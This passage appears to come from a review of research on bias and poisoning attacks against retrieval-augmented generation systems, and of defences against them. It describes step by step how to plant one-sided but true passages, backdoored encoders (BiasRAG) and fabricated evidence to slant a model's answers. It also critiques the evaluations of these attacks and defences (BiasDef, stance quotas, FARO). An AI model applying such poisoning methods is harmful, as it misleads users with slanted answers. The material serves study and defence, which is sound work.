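Bagwe and colleagues' most misleading claim is that the attack reduces utility (normal performance) by less than 0.6%. Accuracy fell from 85.43% to 83.21% in text generation and from 78.93% to 71.12% in question answering. The share of ordinary religion questions with a correct document in the top five results fell from 90.22% to 82.19%.

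A loss of about 8 points would make BiasRAG much easier to notice than the backdoors that Xu and colleagues built. A developer would still need something to compare the encoder with, and if it is newly published, only the attackers have the untampered version. The nearest substitute would be to test the downloaded encoder against a well-known one on the developer's own documents. The developer might then reject the download for poor performance without discovering the backdoor.

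These problems make the measurements less convincing than the mechanism. Xu et al. and Li et al. also found that a tampered encoder can behave almost normally until a chosen signal appears. It remains unknown how often BiasRAG produces an answer that a reader would call stereotyped.

### Two fairness attacks in a survey of the field

In their August 2026 survey, Tran and colleagues name only BRRA and BiasRAG as attacks on fairness, while their table of attacks on accuracy lists more than thirty papers. They class BRRA as corpus poisoning and BiasRAG as a backdoor, and their short description of BiasRAG covers the encoder but not the planted documents.

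The count of two depends partly on how the survey sorts papers. It lists *TrojanRAG* under accuracy, even though Cheng and colleagues tested it on BBQ. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that a single backdoor can serve several purposes, including worsening bias against a group. They found papers by following citations from well-known security and privacy studies and by searching for terms such as "attack", "privacy" and "robustness". Their example terms don't include "fairness" or "bias", so they could have missed work presented as fairness research.

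## December 2025 to October 2026: passages that are true but one-sided

Wu and Saxena (2025), in *Bias Injection Attacks on RAG Databases and Sanitization Defenses*, described an attack in which the attacker only adds text to the knowledge base, and none of the text has to be false. It requires neither access to the operator's system, as BRRA does, nor a tampered encoder, as BiasRAG does. The attack, also known as Epistemic Bias Injection, develops an idea that *BadRAG* had tested with real but slanted news articles.

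### Five places and no false sentence

Suppose a user asks whether a city should ban cars from its centre, and the system retrieves five passages. In this invented example, every passage is true:

| Place | Before planting | After planting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | For: cleaner air after a ban | For: cleaner air after a ban |
| 2 | Against: shops lost customers | For: fewer road injuries |
| 3 | Neutral: how such bans work | For: less noise at night |
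| 4 | For: fewer road injuries | For: more people walking |
| 5 | Against: longer trips for disabled residents | For: new parks on old car parks |

A fact-checker would approve both columns. It checks each passage separately, so its verdict on the passage about noise doesn't depend on whether the passage about lost customers ranks second or seventh. The passages against the ban are still in the knowledge base, but they never reach the generator. Fact-checking does restrict the attacker to true statements, which makes it harder to promote a side with few facts in its favour.

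Wu and Saxena ran an automatic fact-checker, WikiCheck, on their planted passages and on ordinary ones. It could not judge about 70% of the sentences in each group. Of the rest, it rated 73% to 79% as supported in the planted passages and 63% in the ordinary ones. The tool can't separate the two groups, and its results don't establish that the planted passages were true, since it rejected more than a fifth of the planted sentences it could judge. The printed instruction for writing the passages calls for persuasion and a matching stance but does not mention accuracy.

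*Factual Yet One-Sided* has better evidence on this point. Two people checked 252 of its 588 planted documents and, after settling their disagreements, found that the source passages supported every verifiable claim. The documents are therefore faithful to their sources, which is a slightly weaker standard than being true.

### Scoring the slant of a passage

In Wu and Saxena's threat model, the attacker knows the target question but not the retriever's encoder, the generator's parameters or the other documents. The attack has five steps:

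1. A language model writes eight articles that answer the question from different viewpoints.
2. The attacker embeds the articles with any available encoder and gives each a polarization score.
3. The attacker picks the article with the highest or lowest score.
4. A language model writes ten new passages with the same stance and strength.
5. The attacker adds them to the knowledge base.

The score comes from principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the direction in which a set of points is most spread out. If the rows of $E$ are the embeddings of the eight articles, the axis $u$ and the score of a passage $d$ are

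$$u=\arg\max_{\lVert u'\rVert=1}\text{Var}(E\,u')\qquad\qquad\text{PS}(d)=u\cdot h_d$$

Suppose four articles have two-number embeddings, two at (0.6, 0.8) and two at (0.6, −0.8). The pairs differ only in the second number, so the axis is (0, 1) and the scores are 0.8 and −0.8. A milder passage at (0.96, 0.28) scores 0.28. The sign only separates the two ends of the axis and doesn't mean one view is better.

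*Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2024) introduced the score to audit search engines. With the encoder that Wu and Saxena's attacker uses, the score assigned artificial debate articles to the correct side 95% of the time. But it can also reflect vocabulary as well as stance. On a question about copyright and file sharing, the articles supporting the entertainment industry used more legal language, so a neutral text full of legal terms could score as if it supported the industry.

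### How far the answers moved

The main test used 452 debate questions that Ziems and colleagues had generated with a language model, on topics that Wikipedia editors argue over. The knowledge base held 4,662 web pages from Google's top ten results for those questions. The system retrieved five passages and used Llama-3-8B, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model or GPT-4.1 to generate the answer.

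About three quarters of the planted passages were both more relevant and more slanted than the ordinary pages. A single planted passage almost always took one of the five places. Five planted passages took 92% to 93% of the places, and ten took 97% to 98%.

With ten passages, GPT-4.1's average polarization score moved by 122% of its original size in one direction and 201% in the other. The smaller models moved by similar amounts. The scores shifted even though the prompt included an instruction to think critically about the passages. The prompt also instructed the models to form a conclusion, which made a balanced summary less likely.

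These percentages make the shifts look larger than they are because the original scores were close to zero. GPT-4.1's original score was 0.067, so the larger shift is about 0.13 on a scale that runs from −1 to 1 for embeddings of length 1. On questions adapted from HotpotQA, the DeepSeek model's score moved by up to 454%, which was only 0.06. Nobody read the answers to see whether their conclusions had changed, and an answer could also move the score merely by borrowing words from the planted passages.

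The planted passages also had little competition. Each question had roughly ten ordinary pages, so ten planted passages matched them in number. A popular subject on the open web would have far more ordinary pages.

An attacker who doesn't know the exact question could target a whole topic. *Topic-FlipRAG* (2025) did this by lightly rewriting existing passages and adding a short optimized string, and tested up to 40 questions on each topic. On a scale where 0 is opposed and 2 is supportive, the answers moved by 0.48 to 0.49. Answers also varied without an attack, and subtracting that variation left a shift of 0.24 to 0.26. A filter could look for the added string, whereas Wu and Saxena's passages are ordinary prose.

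### BiasDef looks for a slanted group at the top

Wu and Saxena's defence, BiasDef, works between the retriever and the generator. It relies on the attacker needing passages that are both highly relevant and slanted the same way.

1. The retriever returns 20 candidates, four times as many as the generator will read.
2. BiasDef computes a new polarization axis from the candidates, so it doesn't need the attacker's articles.
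3. It tries different relevance thresholds. Each one splits the candidates into a more relevant and a less relevant group, and BiasDef chooses the split where the two groups' polarization scores differ most.
4. It releases passages from the more relevant group if their slant resembles that of the other candidates and releasing them makes the two groups more distinct.
5. It adds passages from outside the group whose embeddings lie close to those still in it.
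6. It discards the group and sends the five most relevant remaining passages to the generator.

The difference in the third step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. BiasDef divides the polarization axis into intervals, and $P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the shares of the more and less relevant groups that fall into interval $i$:

$$\text{KL}(P\,\Vert\,Q)=\sum_iP_i\log\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

Suppose there are only two intervals, "for" and "against". The five most relevant candidates are all for, and of the other fifteen, five are for and ten against. The divergence is then log 3, or about 1.10. If the threshold instead put ten candidates in the top group, with seven for and three against, the remaining ten would be three for and seven against. The divergence would then be only 0.34, so BiasDef would single out the top five.

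Wu and Saxena prove that the correct split is a local peak of this measure if every planted passage is both more relevant and more slanted than every ordinary one. About a quarter of their planted passages did not meet that condition, and these evaded the filter more often. With five negatively slanted passages planted, 60% of those that did not meet the condition evaded the filter, compared with 20% of those that did. An attacker who knew about BiasDef could deliberately write milder passages, but these would probably move the answers less.

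The table shows the results for the positive direction, first without BiasDef and then with it. "Relevant pages" are ordinary pages that human assessors marked as relevant.

| Planted passages | Planted share of top five | Relevant pages' share of top five | Shift in GPT-4.1's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 64% → 55% | none |
| 1 | 20% → 4% | 54% → 50% | 36% → 3% |
| 5 | 92% → 15% | 7% → 42% | 185% → 19% |
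| 10 | 97% → 14% | 2% → 41% | 201% → 21% |

BiasDef removed most of the shift, but it also lost about one in seven relevant pages when there was no attack. Two older methods that favour varied results lost far more, cutting the share of relevant pages from 64% to about 35%. They also let through roughly twice as many planted passages as BiasDef.

The paper's summary figures are less reliable than its table. Wu and Saxena report that BiasDef reduced the DeepSeek model's shift 8.8-fold, but this appears to be an average of six ratios, one of them about 20. Dividing the average shift without BiasDef by the average shift with it gives about 6. They also report that BiasDef left 15% fewer planted passages than the best earlier defence, which adds noise to the question's embedding. The reported shares of planted passages for that earlier defence are almost exactly a fifth of those with no defence,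 yet it did not reduce the slant of the retrieved text. Somebody may have mistakenly divided these shares by five twice, in which case the 15% understates BiasDef's advantage.

### Reserving places for each side

The defence in *Factual Yet One-Sided* labels the stance of every candidate document and controls how many of each stance the generator receives, without trying to identify planted documents.

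The experiment used 210 questions on 42 disputed topics. The researchers had a language model rewrite one-sided material from ProCon, a website that collects arguments for and against public policies, and planted two to seven of the rewritten documents per topic. On average, these accounted for between 6.4% and 18.9% of the ProCon documents on the topic. Another model labelled each answer as supportive (+1), neutral (0) or opposed (−1), and the stance score is the average of these labels.

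With no planted documents, Claude Opus 4.8 scored +0.043. At the highest share, supportive documents raised the score to +0.373, and opposed documents lowered it to −0.325. Even at the lowest share, the 95% intervals for the shifts excluded zero. On average, only 1.7 of the five documents supplied to the generator were planted in the supportive condition, and 1.4 in the opposed one. That is a far smaller proportion than in Wu and Saxena's tests, so these results are stronger evidence that a few one-sided documents can affect a model's answers.

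Four other generators moved in the same direction. Llama 4 Maverick had the largest supportive shift, at +0.495, and Gemma 4 barely moved toward opposition, at −0.095. All of them had instructions to answer directly from the documents and not to refuse, which probably increased the effect.

The defence has three parts:

1. A small classifier labels the 20 highest-ranked documents as for, against or neutral on the question.
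2. The system picks the two highest-ranked documents for, the two highest-ranked against and one neutral document. If a kind is missing, it searches down to rank 50, and then fills any empty places by rank.
3. An added instruction warns the generator that the documents may be unbalanced and asks it to weigh both sides.

These are the stance scores for Claude Opus 4.8 at the highest planted share:

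| Planted documents | No defence | Instruction only | Balancing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive | +0.373 | +0.256 | +0.153 | +0.024 |
| Opposed | −0.325 | −0.291 | +0.038 | +0.019 |

Balancing produced most of the improvement, because an instruction cannot supply the missing arguments. It did not remove all the planted documents, and the generator still received an average of 1.2 in the supportive condition. A method that chose varied documents let through slightly fewer in the opposed condition, but its score was −0.148, against +0.038 for balancing, because five differently worded documents can still argue for the same thing.

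Like Diff-Bias, the stance score can be close to zero even when few answers are neutral.

### Knowing the stance, and knowing which side is right

The quota depends on the classifier, which correctly labelled 90.5% of the planted documents, on topics it had not seen in training. Most of its errors confused "for" with "against". In one case, two planted documents supported voting machines by attacking online voting. Because of their negative tone, the classifier labelled them as against voting machines. They took the two places reserved for that side, which raised the number of planted documents from three to four.

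Because the quota counts documents regardless of their strength, an attacker could deliberately fill the opposing side's two places with weak arguments, if they ranked highly enough. The experiment involved planting documents on only one side at a time and did not test this attack.

The method also assumes that both sides have real evidence, and the researchers chose questions where that was plausible. If nearly all the good evidence supports one answer, a fixed quota would still reserve two of the five places for the other. The quality ratings might not reveal this problem, because the raters judged accuracy only against the supplied evidence. Without an attack, balancing raised the score for coverage of arguments from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5 and left accuracy about the same.

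BiasDef could make a similar mistake for a different reason. If five honest pages rank highest because they have the best evidence, and they all agree, the divergence is the same as for five planted pages. Wu and Saxena acknowledge that nobody can always tell planted passages from naturally one-sided ones.

Ziems and colleagues warn that balancing viewpoints can amplify hate or misinformation. For example, on the question of whether to trust Richard Lynn's national IQ figures, a quota could guarantee his defenders two places even if other researchers had thoroughly discredited the data.

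### From disputed topics to social groups

Both studies measure stance on disputed topics, and neither tests whether one-sided passages make a model stereotype a social group. Wu and Saxena's questions come from a larger set in which about 15% are on religion or sexuality, so some of their questions may concern social groups, but they don't report these separately. The topics in *Factual Yet One-Sided* include birth control, standardized tests and voting machines.

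The claim that the same method would work for stereotypes is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one. Selected statistics about a group can be true and still mislead. Suppose 2 in 1,000 members of group A commit a certain offence, compared with 1 in 1,000 members of group B. A passage could truthfully say that A's members are twice as likely to commit it and leave out that 99.8% of them never do. Five such passages would pass a fact-check, but the right answer to an ambiguous BBQ question would still be "unknown".

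Some related results support the inference. Zhang and colleagues found that sentences about groups can shift BBQ answers, although the sentences they used were blunt generalizations, not accurate statistics. Models can also use stereotypes in arguments without being given any documents. *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (2025) used debate-style prompts and found that, on terrorism, models assigned the stereotyped role to Arabs more than 80% of the time in 27 of 28 combinations of model and language. A document that pushes a model to argue one side of a question about immigration might draw out such associations, but the study could not test this because it did not use retrieval.

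The missing experiment would plant accurate, sourced but selective facts about a group among ordinary documents on the same subject, then compare the model's answers with those it gives when the planted facts are equally accurate but representative. It would measure both how often the model answers "unknown" and how far its answers lean toward the stereotype.

The defences would need the same test, because it isn't clear what a balanced selection of passages about a social group should contain. Two stereotyped passages and two anti-stereotyped ones would meet a quota, but in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a roughly even mixture reduced GPT-3.5's bias without restoring its "unknown" answers.

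## 2026: ordinary documents can lower bias, and their order matters

All the slanted documents described so far moved answers toward their slant. But most knowledge bases hold ordinary text, and in February 2026 Parihar and Cheng reported that retrieving it usually made a model less biased. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct passages from WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, and from a random 0.5% sample of C4, a large crawl of the web. The retriever returned the five closest passages, each about 250 words long.

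The main test combines three sets of sentences, StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and WinoBias, in which the model fills a gap with either a stereotyped or an anti-stereotyped word. BOLD and HolisticBias measure bias in free writing. A lower score means less bias, but scores from different tests aren't comparable.

| Test | Model | No retrieval | WikiText-103 | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined test | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2.72 | 2.33 | 2.31 |
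| Combined test, with step-by-step reasoning | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2.77 | 3.41 | 3.53 |
| Combined test | Mistral-7B | 1.41 | 1.47 | 1.56 |
| BOLD | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6.32 | 5.31 | 4.78 |
| HolisticBias | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.44 |

On the combined test without reasoning, Llama's score fell for nine of ten kinds of bias but rose for socioeconomic bias, from 2.07 to 2.58 with WikiText-103 and 2.48 with C4. Parihar and Cheng ran each experiment only once, so small differences may be noise. The socioeconomic result is harder to dismiss as noise because Mistral's score also rose, from 1.44 to about 2.6 with either collection. Mistral's overall score on the combined test also rose slightly, so the improvement doesn't hold for every model.

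### What a lower score means

For each sentence in the combined test, the score compares the probability of the stereotyped word, $P(s)$, with that of the anti-stereotyped word, $P(a)$:

$$\text{Bias score}=\max\{0,\ \log P(s)-\log P(a)\}$$

With natural logarithms, a stereotyped word that is ten times as likely as the anti-stereotyped word gives a score of 2.3. The score is zero whenever the anti-stereotyped word is more likely, no matter by how much.

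Because the formula ignores preferences in one direction, the average score depends on how strong the model's preferences are as well as on their direction. Suppose the log difference is +2 for one sentence and −2 for another. The model has no overall lean, but its average score is 1 because the −2 counts as zero. If the differences grow to +4 and −4, the average doubles to 2. Retrieved passages could therefore lower the score just by weakening the model's preferences in both directions.

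Parihar and Cheng instead attribute the drop in bias to the variety of the retrieved text, which they say disrupts stereotyped patterns. Their evidence is that the bias scores became less correlated with the toxicity and sentiment of the model's responses. Testing the model with five irrelevant passages would help show whether the content of the documents matters, and including the negative differences in the average would show whether the model's lean had changed.

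The scores for free writing measure how differently the model treats groups. For BOLD, Parihar and Cheng calculated measures such as the percentage of positive continuations for each group, then took the standard deviation across groups. If 40% of continuations about men and 50% of those about women were positive, the score would be about 7.1. Documents that make every continuation read like an encyclopedia entry would reduce that gap. The model would then treat groups more equally, but the lower score would be weak evidence about whether it would repeat a stereotype when asked.

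The results are compatible with the rise in bias that Zhang and colleagues measured in the same Llama model. Every sentence retrieved in that experiment was a stereotype, whereas most encyclopedia articles and web pages contain no claims about which social group does what. The tests also differ, because the gap-filling test has no "unknown" option. It therefore could not have detected the loss of "unknown" answers that both Zhang and colleagues and Hu and colleagues found even when the documents weren't stereotyped.

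Ordinary documents are also no protection against an attack like PoisonedRAG, which works by pushing them out of the top-k.

### Step-by-step reasoning

Parihar and Cheng also had Llama explain its reasoning, citing the documents, before it chose a word. Reasoning without documents barely changed the overall bias score, from 2.72 to 2.77. Adding documents raised it to 3.41 with one collection and 3.53 with the other, with increases in seven of the ten kinds of bias for each. They write that the benefits of retrieval persist with reasoning, but this refers to some of the correlations, while the overall bias score rose.

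Greater certainty may explain part of the change here too. A model that has just written an argument for one word will probably give the other a very low probability, which raises the score whenever the chosen word is the stereotyped one. The average could therefore rise without the model choosing stereotypes more often. Reporting how often it chose each word would have shown whether this happened.

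To test whether the written reasoning influenced the answer, Parihar and Cheng cut off a small sample of explanations after one sentence and after 25%, 50% and 70% of the text, and made the model answer at each point. These early answers matched the final one only 60% of the time, so the rest of the explanation often changed the answer. About 75% of the words in the explanations also appeared in the retrieved documents. Parihar and Cheng treat this as a sign that the model relied on the evidence, but the figure may include common words such as "the".

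Other studies have found mixed effects of reasoning on bias. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that turning reasoning on, without retrieval, reduced implicit social bias in some model families. Reasoning left associations between non-social words intact, which suggests that it may bring out values that developers emphasized in training. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* gives a BBQ example in which a model repeats a stereotype over several sentences of reasoning and then picks the biased answer. Reasoning length was a poor predictor of bias, and disabling reasoning made the models perform worse.

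Llama-3-8B-Instruct reasoned only because it was prompted to, so its results may not apply to models trained to reason. Researchers tested such models with planted evidence in June 2026.

### How one document's slant reaches the answer

Whether retrieval raises or lowers bias depends partly on how the slant of the documents compares with the model's own. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, measured both on the same scale. For a set $S$ of documents or answers,

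$$b=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\big(b_1(s)-b_2(s)\big)$$

where $b_1$ is 1 if the text concerns one group, $b_2$ is 1 if it concerns the other, and both are otherwise 0. On gender, a score of +1 means every text is about women and −1 means every text is about men.

The 145 gender test questions ask for a public figure, such as a famous athlete, so either a man or a woman could be a correct answer. Another 200 questions each offer a liberal and a conservative answer. Kim and colleagues note that their measure, unlike BBQ's, does not test for stereotypes. A system that always names men favors men, but it does so without making an unfounded guess about anyone.

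They retrained a small retriever many times to favour documents about women or with conservative views. For each subject, they connected 20 versions with different leans to six generators and retrieved a single document per question. The results fell close to a straight line:

$$R_b=s\,E_b+L_b+\varepsilon$$

Here $E_b$ is the lean of the retrieved documents, $L_b$ is the generator's lean without documents, and $R_b$ is the lean of the final answers. The sensitivity $s$ is the share of the documents' lean that passes into the answers, and $\varepsilon$ covers other influences, such as the quality of the documents.

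The published scores allow a rough estimate of $s$ for Llama 8B. With the original retriever, the documents scored −0.25 on gender and the answers −0.62. The answers reached zero when the documents scored +0.38. Raising the documents' score by 0.63 thus raised the answers' score by 0.62, so the sensitivity $s$ is about 1.0. The same calculation for politics gives about 0.6.

A neutral retriever is therefore not enough if the generator is biased. Kim and colleagues had to bias the documents toward women to get as many women as men in the answers. A retriever with just 109 million parameters could offset the bias of even Llama 405B. Choosing at random among the eight closest documents didn't help, because most were also about men.

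Kim and colleagues suggest that gender sensitivity was high because developers train models to avoid stereotypes about pronouns and jobs, but not to balance the names of famous people. If so, models may follow documents less closely on questions like those in BBQ, and an attacker could not assume a sensitivity of 1.0 there.

Retraining a retriever is slow and gives only approximate control. In *ReFaRAG*, Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues used a simpler method for political questions. They split the collection into liberal and conservative documents, retrieved the best match from each half and picked one of the two at random. If the system picks the conservative document with probability $m$, the expected lean is $2m-1$, so a probability of 0.7 gives a conservative lean of +0.4.

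With this design, a straight line is almost guaranteed. In an invented example, answers average +0.6 when every document is conservative and −0.8 when every document is liberal. If half the questions get each kind, the expected average is −0.1, midway between the two, whatever happens inside the model. The slope of the line is the informative result. Linearity in Kim and colleagues' experiment is better evidence, because retraining could change the documents for some questions before others, so the line could have curved.

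### Several documents in order

When a system retrieves several documents, a document's position in the prompt may affect how much influence it has. In *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026) gave each position its own weight:

$$R_b=\sum_{p=1}^{k}w_p\,E_b^{\,p}+L_b+\varepsilon$$

$E_b^{\,p}$ is the lean of the documents at position $p$, averaged over the questions, and $w_p$ is the weight of that position.

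In an invented example, the weights are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and the generator has no lean of its own. If all three documents lean +1, the predicted answer score is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = +0.7. Reversing only the first document gives −0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = −0.1, which reverses the overall lean. Reversing only the third gives +0.5.

A linear formula is less certain to work here than with one document. For example, the second document might matter only when it agrees with the first, and adding up their separate effects would miss that.

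Zhao and colleagues estimated the weights for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They used 200 political questions and 220 questions about notable people in 55 occupations, each with two acceptable answers. They varied the lean of the document at each position, testing 36 combinations for two documents, 64 for three and 243 for five. They then fitted the formula to four fifths of the combinations and used it to predict the rest.

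The formula predicted well in at least 18 of the 24 settings, as measured by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. R² was at least 0.899 in all twelve political settings (four models with two, three or five documents). On gender, it was at least 0.987 for every model with two documents, and above 0.97 for Llama with three and five. The worst result was 0.398, for Gemma on gender with five documents. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Gemma's frequent refusals may be part of the reason. All these predictions were for new combinations of documents but the same questions.

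No position mattered most for every model. Llama gave the most weight to early documents on both politics and gender. Gemma did so on politics but spread its weight more evenly on gender. Qwen weighted documents fairly evenly on politics but favoured later ones on gender. On politics, Mistral gave more weight to both ends of the list. *The Cost of Context* (2026) found that when systems used retrieved text to help answer questions about images, their answers shared far more words with the end of the text than with the beginning or middle, although shared wording is only an indirect sign of influence.

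When the system retrieved five documents, some positions had negative weights on gender. A negative weight would mean that a document about a woman in that position made the model more likely to choose a man. Zhao and colleagues suggest that repeated or conflicting information may interfere with the answer. A small negative weight could also be an estimation error where the formula fits poorly.

These results mean that a planted document's rank within the top-k also matters to an attacker. A single planted document could affect Llama much more in first place than in fifth, while on gender questions a lower-ranked one might affect Qwen more. Position matters much less when planted documents fill the whole list, as they nearly did in the main PoisonedRAG tests.

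### The same retriever helped on politics and hurt on gender

Before adjusting anything, Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of ordinary retrieval. Their political collection was evenly balanced, but about three quarters of the Wikipedia biographies that made up their gender collection were of men. In the table, negative scores mean a lean toward liberal answers or toward men.

| Generator | Political lean: no retrieval → five documents | Gender lean: no retrieval → five documents | Gender refusals: no retrieval → five documents |
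|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.72 → −0.25 | −0.07 → −0.66 | 0% → 0% |
| Gemma | −0.10 → −0.14 | −0.03 → −0.42 | 97% → 54% |
| Mistral | −0.23 → −0.37 | 0 → −0.50 | 100% → 5% |
| Qwen | −0.80 → −0.42 | −0.26 → −0.48 | 0% → 0% |

Balanced documents moved the two models with a strong political lean back toward the middle. On gender, all four models started close to balance, and the biographies moved them toward men, even though nobody had planted a biased document. Parihar and Cheng's improvement therefore may not hold for other collections, even those made of good encyclopedia articles.

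The refusals resemble the "unknown" answers that models stopped giving in the BBQ experiments. Without documents, Mistral had a perfect score on gender only because it refused every question. With five biographies, it answered 95% of them. Both answers were acceptable in this test, so answering did no harm in itself. On an ambiguous BBQ question, the same change would produce unfounded guesses.

### Choosing documents to limit the predicted bias

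Once the weights are known, the formula can help choose which documents to retrieve. Zhao and colleagues' method, FARO, looks for the most relevant documents whose predicted answer score is between −0.1 and +0.1.

1. The retriever finds 20 candidates for each question, and each candidate has a group label $a$, such as +1 for a woman's biography and −1 for a man's.
2. FARO adjusts each candidate's relevance score for each position:

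$$\text{Adjusted score}=\text{Rel}-\frac{\mu}{|Q|}\,w_p\,a$$

3. A standard assignment algorithm fills the positions so that the adjusted scores add up to as much as possible.
4. FARO repeats this for 81 values of $\mu$ between −20 and 20. Among the selections that meet the limit, it keeps the one with the highest total relevance.

$|Q|$ is the number of questions, and $\mu$ sets the direction and strength of the adjustment. In a hypothetical case with 200 questions, a $\mu$ of −10 and a position weight of 0.4, the adjustment is 0.02. A man's biography with a relevance of 0.80 drops to 0.78, and a woman's with 0.78 rises to 0.80, so they swap places. The adjustment is smaller at positions with less weight, where a swap would barely change the answers.

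These are the measured scores with five documents:

| Generator | Political lean: ordinary → FARO | Gender lean: ordinary → FARO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.25 → +0.04 | −0.66 → −0.13 |
| Gemma | −0.14 → −0.13 | −0.42 → −0.25 |
| Mistral | −0.37 → +0.08 | −0.50 → −0.15 |
| Qwen | −0.42 → −0.04 | −0.48 → −0.09 |

FARO's predictions met the limit in all 24 settings, and the measured scores met it in 17. Three of the seven misses were on gender with five documents, and another three were Gemma's three political settings. In those political settings, FARO kept the most relevant documents because the formula predicted that they already met the limit, but Gemma's measured scores were between −0.13 and −0.155.

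FARO reduced relevance moderately. On a scale from 0 for the worst possible selection from the 20 candidates to 1 for the best, its selections scored between 0.81 and 1.00. Linear programming, an exact method, gave similar results and was usually faster on these small problems. But it found no solution in two of Qwen's political settings and became slower than FARO with more than about 40 candidates per question.

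The limit applies to the average over all questions, so a system could score zero by naming only men in science and only women in the arts, which would be a stereotyped pattern.

FARO also needs a group label for every document. These labels record whom a document is about but not whether it is fair, which is a problem if somebody has planted text. A planted passage claiming that women are bad at science would probably count as a document about women, and FARO might move it up the list to offset an excess of documents about men. This is an inference from how the method works, since Zhao and colleagues did not test planted documents. Using FARO against stereotypes would require labels for stereotyped and anti-stereotyped content, which are much harder to assign than the gender of a biography's subject.

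*Fair RAG* (2026) describes a method that also acts on the generator. It orders the documents so that the top of the list, at any cutoff, is close to a target mix of groups, and then measures the remaining imbalance. When the generator is nearly undecided between answers, the method slightly adjusts their probabilities. On a task of identifying people's occupations, it had the smallest gap between groups of any method compared and largely preserved accuracy. It requires access to the generator's probabilities and still depends on information about which group each document concerns.

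### Naming a group in the question

Changing the question can also change which documents the retriever returns. *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, cited earlier for its overall failure rates, measured this effect. The researchers made 21 altered versions of each of 100 short texts, adding one term for race, gender, sexual orientation or age to each version, which gave 2,100 pairs of original and altered texts. The system had to classify each text as positive, negative or neutral, and the added term should not have affected its answer.

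The knowledge base held about 140,000 online comments, and the retriever returned four per text. A retrieval counted as unfair if adding the term changed the number of toxic comments among the four, which happened in 599 pairs (28.5%). Race accounted for the most changes, followed by sexual orientation (29%), gender (13%) and age (8%). These are shares of all the changes, so a category with more of the 21 terms would have a larger share even if the retriever were no more sensitive to it.

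The final classification changed in 18% of pairs with Mistral-7B, 30% with Llama-3.2-3B and 33% with a Llama-based NVIDIA model. The researchers conclude that retrieval was the main cause, because race was also the largest category among the final changes. But the same pattern would appear if the generators reacted to race terms directly. A run without retrieval would have separated the two explanations.

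The 599 pairs include both increases and decreases in toxicity, and adding any word to a text is likely to cause some change. Adding neutral terms, such as "tall" or "left-handed", would have shown how much of the effect is specific to social groups.

A collection of online comments, about 8% of them toxic, is a harsher setting than a typical company's help pages. But the result suggests that an attacker may not need BiasRAG's tampered encoder to target questions about a particular group. An ordinary retriever already responds to a group's name, so a planted passage that mentions the group could rank higher when a question names it, even if the group is irrelevant to what the user is asking.

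## June 2026: invented evidence is tested on newer models

The BRRA and BiasRAG experiments used no language model newer than early 2025. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLM Viewpoints through Fabricated Evidence Injection*, tested biased text on later models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.7 Opus. A language model rewrites a biased claim with invented statistics and studies so that it seems to rest on research. The attacker puts this text into the target model's context with an instruction to use it. The experiments used no retriever, so they test only PoisonedRAG's generation condition, which concerns what a model writes once it has the text.

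### Planted sentences worked on age but hardly on race or gender

The comparison closest to RAG used other attackers' texts. Yang and colleagues gave three models a short supporting sentence in the style of PoisonedRAG, or a slanted document made with part of *Topic-FlipRAG*, and used the same instruction as in their own attack. GPT-4o then scored each answer from 1 (contradicts the claim) to 10 (fully supports it). The full attack has two versions, which differ in the model that writes the evidence. These are averages for GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3:

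| Stereotypes about | No attack | PoisonedRAG-style | Topic-FlipRAG-style | Full attack, weaker version | Full attack, stronger version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 7.5 | 8.2 |
| Gender | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 8.8 |
| Sexual orientation | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 7.6 | 8.7 |
| Religion | 2.1 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 8.2 | 9.1 |
| Physical appearance | 1.8 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 8.3 | 9.2 |
| Occupation | 1.3 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 8.7 | 9.5 |
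| Age | 2.3 | 7.1 | 7.6 | 8.8 | 9.4 |

Models are evidently much harder to persuade to support a planted stereotype about race or gender than to repeat a planted wrong fact, but for stereotypes about age and occupation, a single planted sentence produced most of the effect.

The small differences in the table aren't reliable. The PoisonedRAG-style scores come from ten claims per category. The no-attack scores probably don't come from the same ten claims, because they match the averages for direct questions over the whole dataset in ten of the eleven categories tested (four of the eleven were not about stereotypes). The choice of claims could therefore explain all of the rise from 2.2 to 2.6 on race, but not all of the rise from 2.3 to 7.1 on age.

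Yang and colleagues also labelled the answers on 20 topics for each method. Models given PoisonedRAG-style text attributed the claim to an outside source in 14 of the 20 answers, and added a disclaimer or an opposing view in 11. Under the full attack, they attributed the claim in one answer, added a disclaimer or an opposing view in two, and added new arguments for the claim in 13. A user who reads that "one source claims" something has a reason to doubt it, which is missing when the model states the claim as its own.

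### What the support score can show

Twenty people rated 30 of the answers, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.955 with GPT-4o's, where 1 would be a perfect match. Much of that correlation could come from mixing normal and attacked answers in the sample. In a sample of 100 claims, GPT-4o gave normal answers an average of 2.09 and attacked ones 8.77. If half the rated answers were of each kind, and the people and GPT-4o each strayed from those averages by about a point at random, the correlation would still be about 0.92, even though they agreed only by chance on which attacked answers were worse. The check therefore supports only the large gaps in the table.

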